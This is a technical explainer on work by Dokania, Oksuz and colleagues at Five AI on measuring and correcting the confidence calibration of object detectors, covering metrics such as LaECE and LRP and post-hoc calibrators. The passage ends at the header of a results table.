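# Puneet Dokania and colleagues at Five AI on the calibration of object detectors

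## What a detector's confidence score means, and who did this work

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds objects in an image. It reports each one as a *detection*, consisting of a box around the object, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score should reflect how good the detection is, but often it does not. Between 2023 and 2024, Puneet Dokania and four colleagues at the British self-driving company Five AI published three papers on how to measure this mismatch, how to correct it, and what the corrected scores can be used for.

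Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a junction and its detector reports another car ahead with confidence 0.8. Tracking software has to link that box with boxes from earlier frames, and the motion planner has to decide whether to brake. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues at Bosch's research division and Ulm University pointed out in *Can We Trust You?* (2019) that both can use the score as an input. If boxes scored 0.8 turn out to be real cars eight times in ten, the planner can weigh the risk of a collision against the risk of braking unnecessarily. If they turn out to be real only five times in ten, the same planner will often brake for cars that aren't there. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Even when the car is real, its box may be inaccurate. A box that cuts off the car's front metre, for example, puts it further away than it is.

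### From raw boxes to a list of detections

The usual measure of a box's fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect fit gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. IoU falls quickly as a box moves out of place. If a correctly sized box is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, IoU drops to 0.67, and if it is shifted by half its width, IoU drops to 0.33.

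To count successes and failures, an evaluator picks an IoU threshold, commonly 0.5. A detection is a true positive if its label is right and its box reaches that IoU with a real object. Any other detection is a false positive, as is a second box on a car that already has one. A real object that no detection matches is a false negative, or a miss. The result depends on the threshold, so the box that slid by a fifth passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.75.

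A network's raw output contains a large number of boxes, many of them on empty background or on the same object as another box. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, describe the usual clean-up. Software drops the boxes the network labels as background, removes duplicates, and keeps the highest-scoring detections that remain. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs for testing detectors, it keeps up to 100 per image.

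Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a preset limit, then repeats with the highest-scoring box still left. It can choose which box to keep only by score, because the true box is unknown when the detector is running. Suppose two heavily overlapping boxes cover the same van. The first has a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6 with the van, and the second has a score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.85. NMS keeps the first and deletes the second, even though the second fits the van better. Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues therefore argued in *MoCaE* (2023) that the ideal score to pass to NMS is the box's IoU with the object.

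Even after these steps, the common detector ATSS returns an average of 86.4 detections per image on COCO's validation set, where images hold 7.3 objects on average, so at least 79 detections are surplus. The surplus does little harm on a benchmark, but a planner could not use such output. Engineers therefore set an operating threshold and discard every detection that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms but also makes the system miss more objects.

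Choosing a threshold is also difficult because detectors compute their scores in different ways. ATSS multiplies its class confidence by an estimate of how close a location is to the object's centre. PAA, a detector with the same architecture, takes the geometric mean of class confidence and predicted IoU. RS R-CNN learns its scores through a ranking-based loss. When Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues ran all three on the same 2,500 COCO images, RS R-CNN's scores were far higher than those of ATSS, although the detectors perform similarly, so a score of 0.8 means different things for the two.

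### Calibration, first for a classifier

Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual performance. For an image classifier, which gives one label per image, the definition is short. Of all the predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

Few predictions share exactly the same score, so in practice researchers sort them into bins, for instance 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

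$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{N_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ are the bin's average confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 600 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. The second has 400, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in both bins because its confidence exceeds its accuracy; if its accuracy were higher than its confidence, it would be underconfident. The formula takes absolute values, so gaps in different bins cannot cancel, but errors within a bin can. A bin's average confidence may therefore match its accuracy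 even when many of its individual scores are off.

A detector can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Feng and colleagues tracked the training of a detector that works on laser scans rather than photographs. Its estimates of one position coordinate kept getting more accurate, but after the 65th pass through the data their calibration error tended to rise. The finished detector's class scores were too high below 0.7 and too low above it, so raising or lowering all of them would not have fixed the problem.

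### Why detection is harder

A classifier's answer is right or wrong. A detection can have the right label and the wrong place, and by any amount.

One approach is to calibrate the label and the box separately. Feng and colleagues calibrated the class score as they would for a classifier, and had the network predict a range for each box coordinate, so that 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania considered a definition of this kind but rejected it because it applies to a single quantity, whereas a box has four coordinates, and because it doesn't directly measure the box's accuracy. A detector with inaccurate boxes can satisfy it if its ranges are wide enough. Oksuz and colleagues wanted the single score that every detector already produces to reflect both the label and the box's location.

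The easy way to extend ECE to object detectors is to replace accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are true positives, which gives the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). But two detectors with equal precision can differ considerably in how well their boxes fit, and D-ECE does not measure that difference. The Five AI group's alternative, the localisation-aware error (LaECE), also accounts for box fit, measured by IoU.

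The varying number of answers is also a problem. A classifier gives one answer per image, but two detectors may return six boxes and 86 boxes for the same photograph, and an average over detections shifts with the number of boxes. Missed objects have no score at all. A detector that reported only the most obvious car in each image, with confidence 1.0 and a perfect box, would be perfectly calibrated but dangerous on the road, because it would leave out everything else. A calibration figure therefore needs an accuracy figure next to it, and the choice of accuracy figure matters more than it might seem.

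### Average precision and LRP

Average precision (AP) is the usual accuracy score, and higher is better. To compute it for one class, an evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list, recording at each step the precision so far and the recall, which is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. On COCO, the headline figure is AP averaged over the classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

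AP depends on the order of a detector's scores, not their size. Halving every score leaves AP unchanged, so AP does not show that kind of miscalibration. AP also does not help in choosing an operating threshold, because extra low-scoring detections may add some recall and cannot lower the part of the precision-recall curve set by higher-scoring ones. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) plotted AP against the threshold for five detectors, and AP was highest with no threshold in every case. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania add two older criticisms, that AP uses IoU only to accept or reject a box and that precision-recall curves with quite different shapes can have the same area.

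All three papers come from a group with a stake in the alternative. Kemal Oksuz had already proposed the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) with other co-authors, who extended it in *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020). With $N_{TP}$, $N_{FP}$ and $N_{FN}$ for the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses, and $\tau$ for the IoU threshold that decides what counts as a match,

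$$\mathrm{LRP} = \frac{1}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N_{TP}} \frac{1-\mathrm{IoU}_i}{1-\tau} + N_{FP} + N_{FN} \right).$$

Every false positive and every miss counts as an error of 1. A match has an error of 0 if its box is perfect, and close to 1 if its IoU barely reaches $\tau$. LRP is the average of these errors, so 0 is best and 1 is worst. Because LRP penalises surplus detections, it is lowest at an intermediate confidence threshold. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania found this threshold to be near 0.30 for ATSS and near 0.70 for the older detector Faster R-CNN. Either setting leaves about six detections per image, much closer to the 7.3 objects actually there.

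An example shows how the formula works. A detector matches 8 objects with a mean IoU of 0.8, reports 2 false positives that touch no object, and misses 2 objects. At $\tau = 0.5$ each match costs on average 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so

$$\mathrm{LRP} = \frac{8 \times 0.4 + 2 + 2}{12} = 0.60.$$

At $\tau = 0$ each match costs only 0.2, and the same detections give

$$\mathrm{LRP} = \frac{8 \times 0.2 + 2 + 2}{12} \approx 0.47.$$

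Kuzucu and colleagues report LRP, for which lower is better, in percent at two thresholds. Deformable DETR, the detector they use most, scores 66.3 at a threshold of 0.5 and 57.3 at a threshold of 0 on the same COCO test images, a difference that comes only from the change of scale. Cal-DETR, a version of it trained for better calibration, scores 66.0 and 56.2, so it is slightly more accurate at both thresholds. But readers can easily mix the two scales when comparing papers, or even within one paper. If they compare Cal-DETR's 66.0 from one table with Deformable DETR's 57.3 from another, Cal-DETR appears to be almost nine points worse.

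### The authors and Five AI

The slides for the first paper, by Puneet Dokania, Kemal Oksuz and Tom Joy, list Dokania as Director of Research at Five AI and Senior Researcher at Oxford University, and the other two as research scientists at Five AI. Selim Kuzucu worked on the third paper as an intern with the company's Oxford team. Jonathan Sadeghi, also at Five AI, joined for that paper only.

According to Bosch, Five AI started in 2016. It built software for self-driving cars and by 2022 was concentrating on a cloud platform where engineers could develop and test such software. That April, Bosch, the German car-parts and technology company, announced that it was buying the firm for an undisclosed sum. Five AI then had its headquarters in Cambridge and 140 employees at six British sites, the Associated Press (2022) reported in *Germany’s Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five*.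 All three calibration papers therefore appeared under Bosch's ownership, although they list Five AI Ltd. as the affiliation. According to a 2026 press release on the website of Zenzic, the British body that promotes connected and automated vehicles, Five AI is wholly owned by Bosch and is developing a simulation tool for testing automated driving, with government funding.

According to his own page, Dokania is a senior researcher in the Torr Vision Group at Oxford and leads a global effort at Bosch to build foundation models for driving. These are large general-purpose networks that others can adapt to particular driving tasks. He works from Five AI's Oxford office and helps shape the company's research agenda.

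Dokania worked on the calibration of classifiers before he turned to detectors. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), written with Jishnu Mukhoti and others, is about a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already easily gets right. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2023), written with Joy and others, is about correcting a classifier's confidence by an amount that varies with the input.

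Oksuz, Joy and Dokania published the first of the three detector papers at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023 and posted it online that July. They set out to define and test a "self-aware" detector, one that can reject an image it is not fit to handle, gives calibrated scores for the images it accepts, and keeps working when conditions change.

Oksuz, Kuzucu, Joy and Dokania released *MoCaE*, short for "mixture of calibrated experts", in September 2023, and Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it in 2024. They aimed to merge the outputs of several existing detectors into one better set by calibrating each detector first.

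Kuzucu and Oksuz contributed equally to the third paper, with Sadeghi and Dokania as co-authors. They presented it orally at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Milan in autumn 2024. They set out to examine how the field had been judging the calibration of detectors, propose a sounder procedure, and adapt two lightweight post-hoc calibrators, functions that correct the scores of an already trained detector, to object detection.

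## Measuring whether the scores can be trusted

A calibration error compares a detector's scores with its performance, and researchers have defined performance in several ways. The Five AI papers use four measures, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures and one bin

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, evaluated detectors with D-ECE, which is the classifier's ECE with precision in place of accuracy. Researchers usually compute it over ten bins:

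$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{N_j}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}_j - \mathrm{prec}_j\bigr|$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of detections in bin $j$ and $N$ is the total. Under D-ECE, a score should equal the probability that the detection is a true positive.

Oksuz and colleagues replaced precision with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the true positives. They used 25 bins and computed the error separately for each of the $K$ classes before averaging, so that common classes would not dominate the result. With a superscript $c$ for the class, their measure is

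$$\mathrm{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{N_j^c}{N^c}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}_j^c - \mathrm{prec}_j^c \times \overline{\mathrm{IoU}}{}_j^c\,\bigr|.$$

In 2024 Kuzucu and colleagues set the IoU threshold to 0, so that any overlap can count as a match. Precision then drops out of the formula. What remains is the mean IoU of all detections in the bin, with 0 for those that match nothing:

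$$\mathrm{LaECE}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{N_j^c}{N^c}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}_j^c - \overline{\mathrm{IoU}}{}_j^c\,\bigr|$$

Their other measure, LaACE0, has no shared bins. It averages the gap between score $p_i$ and IoU over individual detections:

$$\mathrm{LaACE}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N^c}\sum_{i=1}^{N^c} \bigl|\,p_i - \mathrm{IoU}_i\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a bin holds ten detections of one class with a mean score of 0.80. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, seven are true positives, with a mean IoU of 0.8. The other three have IoUs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Precision is 0.7, so the D-ECE gap is 0.10. The LaECE target is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the gap is 0.24. The LaECE0 target is the mean IoU of all ten detections, (5.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0) / 10 = 0.63, so the gap is 0.17. The detector is overconfident by all three measures. Lowering every score by 0.10 would close the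 D-ECE gap but leave a LaECE gap of 0.14.

Kuzucu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a street photograph in which Deformable DETR finds two cars. The left box has an IoU of 0.74 with its car, and the right box has an IoU of 0.48.

| Measure | A score should match | Gap in the example bin | Ideal score, left car | Ideal score, right car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | precision | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
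| LaECE (threshold 0.5) | precision × mean IoU of true positives | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE0 | mean IoU of all detections | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| LaACE0 | each detection's own IoU | at least 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ideal scores in the table are those a detector would give if it knew everything about each box. A detector that cannot tell which of its boxes are good can still reach a D-ECE of 0 by scoring them all at 0.7, if 70% of them are true positives.

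The right-hand car shows why the group replaced its 2023 measure, LaECE. The box covers a good part of the car, yet LaECE sets the ideal score to 0, the same as for a box on empty road. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that a score of 0.48 would give the rest of the system more information. Their argument is strongest at a threshold of 0.5, which they use for the illustration. The 2023 experiments used 0.10, and at that threshold LaECE already gives the car an ideal score of 0.48. LaECE also barely changed between thresholds of 0 and 0.5 when the group tested it on Faster R-CNN. In practice, LaECE0 therefore helps mostly by giving evaluators one less setting to choose.

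### Scatter that a calibrator cannot remove

LaACE0 is a mean absolute error, so it can rise when a binned measure such as LaECE0 falls. Suppose all ten detections in the example score exactly 0.80, and each of the seven true positives has an IoU of exactly 0.8. The other three scores are off by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so LaACE0 is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.17. A calibrator that uses only the score has to give all ten the same new score. If it lowers them to 0.63, LaECE0 falls to 0, but LaACE0 rises to 0.24 because the seven scores that were right are now 0.17 too low. No shared score can bring LaACE0 below 0.17, because a mean absolute error is smallest at the median IoU, which here is 0.8.

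Getting below that floor requires information other than the score. Küppers and colleagues found that calibration error depends strongly on where an object lies in the image and grows towards the edges. They built calibrators that use the bounding box as well as the score, and such a calibrator could in principle remove some of the scatter.

Kuzucu and colleagues prove that LaACE0 is never smaller than LaECE0, because errors of opposite sign cancel within LaECE0's bins, whereas LaACE0 counts each detection's error separately. On their COCO test images, uncalibrated Deformable DETR has a LaECE0 of 12.7% and a LaACE0 of 27.1%, so more than half of the error per detection cancels inside the 25 bins. LaECE0 climbed towards 27.1% as they raised the number of bins to 12,800, so two LaECE0 figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of bins.

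### Which detections enter the calculation

All four measures average over detections, so changing the set of detections changes the result. Oksuz and colleagues showed this on COCO. When a detector returned fewer detections than the limit for an image, they filled the remaining places with dummy detections, each with a random class, a one-pixel box and a score of 0. Because the dummies match no objects, their scores are perfectly calibrated, even though they are useless as detections.

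Faster R-CNN normally returned 33.9 detections per image, with a LaECE of 15.1%. With dummy detections added up to a limit of 500, its LaECE fell to 0.9% while AP stayed at 39.9. A researcher who reported only LaECE and AP would have seen a detector with unchanged accuracy and almost perfect calibration. LRP, which counts every false positive, rose from 86.5% to 99.2%. LaECE fell because it weights each bin by size. Adding 90 dummies to the ten detections in the worked example lowers its LaECE from 0.24 to 0.024.

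Real detectors produce something similar without any help, since most of their raw output consists of low-scoring boxes. The results for ATSS on COCO show what happens as the threshold removes them:

| Operating threshold | LaECE (%) | LRP (%) | AP | Detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.7 | 95.1 | 42.8 | 86.4 |
| 0.30 | 20.2 | 60.5 | 35.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.50 | 26.6 | 78.4 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
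| 0.70 | 12.3 | 96.3 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| lowest LRP, set per class | 18.3 | 60.2 | 36.7 | 6.0 |

The two settings with the lowest LaECE would both be useless in a car. LaECE is lowest with no confidence threshold, because the surplus boxes dilute the error. It is next lowest at a threshold of 0.70, where ATSS detects about one object for every three images.

Most earlier studies avoided the surplus by computing D-ECE only on detections that scored above 0.30, while taking AP from the top 100 detections per image. The two figures therefore describe different outputs, and no deployed system produces both. Kuzucu and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods depends on the threshold. Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE among the methods they compared at 0.30, but temperature scaling, a post-hoc calibrator with a single parameter, clearly beat it at every other threshold. Among five ordinary detectors,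 RS R-CNN came last at 0.30 and first at 0.70.

A fixed threshold also distorts accuracy comparisons. At 0.50, RS R-CNN leads Deformable DETR by about 10 points of AP and ATSS by about 20. Nearly all of that lead comes from RS R-CNN's high scores, which put more of its boxes above the threshold. With a suitable threshold for each detector, Deformable DETR is ahead of RS R-CNN by 1.4 points of LRP, and RS R-CNN is ahead of ATSS by only 0.8.

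The group proposes giving each model its own thresholds. The evaluator tries a range of thresholds for each class on validation images and keeps the one with the lowest LRP, then applies those thresholds to the test images and computes both calibration and accuracy on the remaining detections. Padding the output with empty boxes or discarding nearly everything no longer helps, because LRP is high in both cases. The procedure also doesn't artificially improve calibration scores. ATSS has a LaECE of 18.3% at its LRP-optimal thresholds, more than twice the figure for its raw output.

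How well the thresholds work depends on how closely the test images match the validation images. The group set thresholds for a Faster R-CNN on nuImages, a set of driving photographs, then tested the detector on another driving set, BDD100K. It missed 58.1% of the objects, although only 13.2% of its detections were false. With well-chosen thresholds, those two rates would normally be closer. The thresholds were too high for the new images, and nobody could have known that without labels for those images.

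### A measure without bins

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, approached the problem from statistics. They object to bins because the result depends on where the bin edges fall, and because in many cases a binned estimate does not approach the true error however much data one collects. Their alternative compares each detection's score with a weighted average of how correct the *other* detections are, giving most weight to those with similar scores:

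$$\widehat{\mathrm{CE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} k(p_i,p_j)\,\psi(\mathrm{IoU}_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} k(p_i,p_j)} - p_i\,\right|$$

The kernel $k$ is large when two scores are close and small when they are far apart. The link function $\psi$ turns IoU into a degree of correctness. If $\psi$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, a score should equal precision, as under D-ECE. If $\psi$ leaves IoU unchanged, a score should equal mean IoU, the condition LaECE0 adopted a year later. The estimate approaches the true error as the data grow. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, so engineers can add it to a training loss. They still have to choose the kernel's width, but the estimate has no edges at which a detection jumps from one bin to the next.

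Kuzucu and colleagues accept that this framework covers both D-ECE and LaECE. Their objection is to how its authors used it. Popordanoska and colleagues discarded detections below a fixed score of 0.50, and they averaged calibration errors over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as COCO does for AP. Take a single detection with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of $p$, and average D-ECE over just two thresholds, 0.50 and 0.75. At 0.50 the detection is a true positive and its error is $1-p$. At 0.75 it is a false positive and its error is $p$. The average is

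$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-p)+p\bigr] = 0.50,$$

whatever the score. With all ten COCO thresholds the same thing happens to the left-hand car, whose IoU of 0.74 passes five of them and fails five.

Averaging over thresholds does less damage for a whole bin, but it still does some. If precision in a bin is 0.9 at the lower threshold and 0.6 at the higher one, every mean score between 0.6 and 0.9 gives the same average error of 0.15. Scores outside that range give a larger error, so the measure is less able to distinguish between scores but is not meaningless. The kernel is not the cause of this problem. When IoU itself is the link, $\psi$ has no threshold to average over.

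Popordanoska and colleagues also proved that the mean absolute gap between score and IoU is an upper bound on the calibration error, not an estimate of it. They were criticising training losses of that form, but Kuzucu and colleagues later reported the same quantity as LaACE0. LaACE0 is better read as the typical error when someone uses the score to predict a box's IoU. That error is useful to know, but a high value need not mean that the scores are miscalibrated.

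### Missed objects

None of these measures counts missed objects, which is why the Five AI group prints LRP next to the calibration error. LaECE0 and LaACE0 even leave out any class for which the detector reports nothing at all. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, put misses into the calibration measure itself. Their object-level calibration error (OCE) averages over the $M$ real objects instead of the detections:

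$$\mathrm{OCE}_\tau = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathbb{1}[c=c_k]-\bar p_k(c)\bigr)^2$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c=c_k]$ is 1 for the object's true class and 0 for the rest. The term $\bar p_k(c)$ is the average probability of class $c$ over the boxes the system kept whose IoU with object $k$ is at least $\tau$. If one box covers a pedestrian and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0 to every other class, the pedestrian contributes 0.01. If the system also keeps a duplicate box with a pedestrian probability of 0.1, the average drops to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.25. If it discards both boxes, the contribution is 1.

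Park and colleagues varied the operating threshold for four detectors of the DETR family, which includes Deformable DETR and Cal-DETR. D-ECE and LaECE0 were both lowest with the threshold close to 1.0, where almost no detections remain. OCE was lowest near 0.3 for Cal-DETR and near 0.5 for UP-DETR, which is also evidence against using one fixed threshold for every model. They acknowledge that LRP finds a sensible threshold too, but note that it ignores the quality of the confidence scores. They also call LRP a measure of localisation, although it counts false positives and missed objects as well.

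OCE ignores false alarms that overlap no real object. A detector could confidently place a box on an empty stretch of road, causing a planner to brake, without changing its OCE. OCE also doesn't measure calibration alone. A detector that gives a probability of 0.6 to objects it is right about 60% of the time is still penalized for its uncertainty. OCE accounts for missed objects, but it would need a count of false alarms beside it, much as LaECE0 needs LRP.

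### Whether IoU is the right target

Using IoU as the target combines two things in one number, whether an object is there and how well the box fits. Suppose two detectors each report ten cars at a score of 0.5. The first has found ten real cars, each with an IoU of 0.5. The second has found five cars with perfect boxes and put five more boxes on empty road. LaECE0 is 0 for both, although a planner should treat them very differently. D-ECE at a threshold of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, while LaACE0 gives 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Which detector has the better scores depends on whether the planner uses them to judge if a car exists or how accurate its box is.

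In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) raised a different objection, that IoU is the wrong measure for very small objects. They used HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 infrared images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres, in which a person fills 0.09% of the image on average. The smallest people occupy a box of about 4 by 12 pixels. If a detector's box is the right size but is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically, its IoU is 0.30, and it counts as a false positive at the usual threshold. The same error on a box of 32 by 96 pixels gives an IoU of about 0.87.

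Their replacement is the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD), which other researchers had already used to train detectors for tiny objects. It treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve and measures how far one curve is from the other:

$$\mathrm{NWD} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{d_x^2+d_y^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta w}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta h}{2}\right)^2}\right)$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the distances between the box centres, $\Delta w$ and $\Delta h$ are the differences in width and height, and $C$ is a typical box size for the dataset, 15.6 pixels for HIT-UAV. Despite its name, NWD measures similarity, and a score of 1 is a perfect fit. The misplaced box scores 0.87 whether the person is tiny or large.

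Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% had an NWD above 0.5. Zhang and Su take these to be correct detections that IoU rejects. That figure depends on the cut-off and would be 99.2% at 0.3. These boxes were typically 4.5 pixels off centre, and the median person is only 12 pixels wide, so not everyone would call them correct.

The training results are firmer. Zhang and Su trained the detector YOLOv8-s with a calibration loss that raises the score of a box whose IoU passes the threshold and lowers it otherwise. They split the images by how clearly people stood out from the background, and calibration got worse in every group. The error rose from 0.0689 to 0.0761 in the hardest group, from 0.0649 to 0.0733 in the middle one and from 0.0653 to 0.0682 in the easiest. When they used NWD as the target instead, the error measured with NWD was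 lower than with the IoU loss in all three groups, and mean AP hardly changed (0.9356 against 0.9347). Measuring with NWD favours the method trained on it, but a separate check based only on the distance between centres also supported that method. They call their error LaECE, but it has no bins. It averages the absolute gap within each image and then across images, so it is related to LaACE0.

NWD would not suit a car's camera in its current form, because $C$ is fixed for the whole dataset. With the HIT-UAV value of $C$, a box that is off by 10 pixels on a truck 300 pixels wide would have an NWD of 0.53 and an IoU of 0.94. Zhang and Su expected NWD to help less with large objects for this reason, and they found that it helped less on FLIR, which has a wider range of object sizes.

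## Correcting the scores of a trained detector

An engineer whose detector gives miscalibrated scores can either retrain it with an extra term in the loss or correct its scores afterwards. Several papers from 2022 and 2023 used retraining and reported that it worked better. Kuzucu and colleagues found that correcting the scores worked better when they fitted the corrections on suitable images. Their method also takes far less computation, because the detector itself doesn't change.

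### From held-out images to corrected scores

The procedure starts with labelled images that the detector did not see in training but that come from the same collection. For COCO, and for a set of German street scenes called Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues split the public validation images at random, using one half for fitting and the other for testing. Each half had 2,500 images for COCO and 250 for Cityscapes. They then took four steps for every class:

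1. They chose a calibration threshold, the cut-off with the lowest LRP, and discarded every detection below it.
2. They paired each remaining score with the IoU of its box, or with 0 if the box matched no object.
3. They fitted a calibrator, a function from score to IoU, to these pairs.
4. They corrected the scores and chose an operating threshold on the new scale, again by LRP.

In use, the software drops detections below the first threshold, passes the rest through the calibrator for their class, and drops those whose corrected score falls below the second threshold. The first threshold keeps the surplus low-scoring boxes from dominating the fit. The second is needed because the calibrator changes the scale of the scores. If no detection of a class passes the first threshold, the scores for that class stay as they are.

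### Choosing the function

Platt scaling turns a score into log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and turns the result back into a score:

$$p^{\text{cal}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad a \ge 0$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and its inverse is $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A score of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, the log-odds fall to 0.89, which corresponds to a score of about 0.71.

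In classification, the targets for fitting $a$ and $b$ are normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kuzucu and colleagues used the IoU as the target instead, and minimised the cross-entropy

$$-\bigl[\mathrm{IoU}\,\ln p^{\text{cal}} + (1-\mathrm{IoU})\,\ln(1-p^{\text{cal}})\bigr],$$

which is smallest for a detection when its corrected score equals its IoU.

Temperature scaling, the only post-hoc method in most earlier comparisons, divides the log-odds by a single number $T$. It is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and no shift. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 whatever $T$ is, and no other score can cross 0.5. Like the Platt example, a temperature of 1.56 lowers 0.8 to 0.71, but it raises 0.2 to 0.29, while the Platt example lowers 0.2 to 0.13. Temperature scaling therefore can't fix a detector whose scores are too high across the whole range.

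Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the data in squared error, without assuming a formula for it. Suppose three detections have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and IoUs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The second detection has a higher score than the first but a lower IoU, so the method replaces both IoUs with their mean. The corrected scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

Such ties slightly lower AP, because AP depends on the order of the scores. Deformable DETR's AP on COCO dropped from 44.1 to 43.7 with one version of isotonic regression and stayed at 44.1 with Platt scaling, which keeps the order within each class.

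In their 2023 paper, Oksuz and colleagues considered two calibrators besides isotonic regression. Histogram binning sorts scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the performance observed there. Unlike isotonic regression, it can give a higher-scoring bin a lower corrected value. Linear regression fits a straight line from score to performance. It reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 43.3% to 17.7% but slightly raised that of ATSS, from 15.7% to 16.8%. Faster R-CNN was badly overconfident, and even a straight line could remove most of that overconfidence, while ATSS had much less to correct.

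### The case for calibrating during training

Cal-DETR was the strongest train-time method on COCO. Munir and four colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They designed it for DETR-family detectors, which refine each candidate object through a stack of layers. If a candidate's class scores vary a lot from layer to layer, the method treats the candidate as uncertain and shrinks its log-odds towards zero. During training it also blends the log-odds of different objects and softens their labels to match, which discourages extreme scores.

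Munir and colleagues argued that a post-hoc calibrator needs labelled held-out images, which a developer may not have. They also wanted scores that stayed calibrated when the images changed, and they reported better results than other train-time methods on both familiar and shifted images.

The comparisons with post-hoc methods were less fair. By convention, researchers fitted the calibrator on a different dataset from the one they tested on. For COCO they used Objects365, another large photo collection, and for Cityscapes they used the American driving set BDD100K. Kuzucu and colleagues measured the effect of this practice. On COCO, uncalibrated Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 12.8%, and Cal-DETR had 8.7%. Isotonic regression raised Deformable DETR's D-ECE to 14.2% when fitted on Objects365, but lowered it to 1.3% when fitted on COCO.

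The plain detectors in these comparisons were also undertrained. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images and COCO has 118,000, yet researchers trained Deformable DETR on both for 50 passes through the data. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes for 200 passes with larger images. The plain detector's D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, and its AP rose from 26.8 to 36.1. Cal-DETR's D-ECE also fell with the longer schedule, from 8.4% to 4.0%, but Cal-DETR no longer beat the plain detector.

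That result doesn't show that Cal-DETR makes calibration worse, because the group kept Cal-DETR's other settings as they were, and a different balance between the loss terms might have suited the longer schedule better. On the Cityscapes test half, with thresholds chosen by LRP, the two are nearly equal, at 3.5% for plain Deformable DETR and 3.4% for Cal-DETR. Most of the advantage that earlier papers had found on Cityscapes came from comparing Cal-DETR with an undertrained detector.

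### Results on COCO and Cityscapes

Kuzucu and colleagues then compared the methods using their own measures, choosing thresholds separately for each model. Each row below uses Deformable DETR or a retrained version of it. TCD and BPC are earlier train-time methods. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | COCO LaECE0 | COCO LaACE0 | COCO LRP | Cityscapes LaECE0 | Cityscapes LaACE0 | Cityscapes LRP |
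|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
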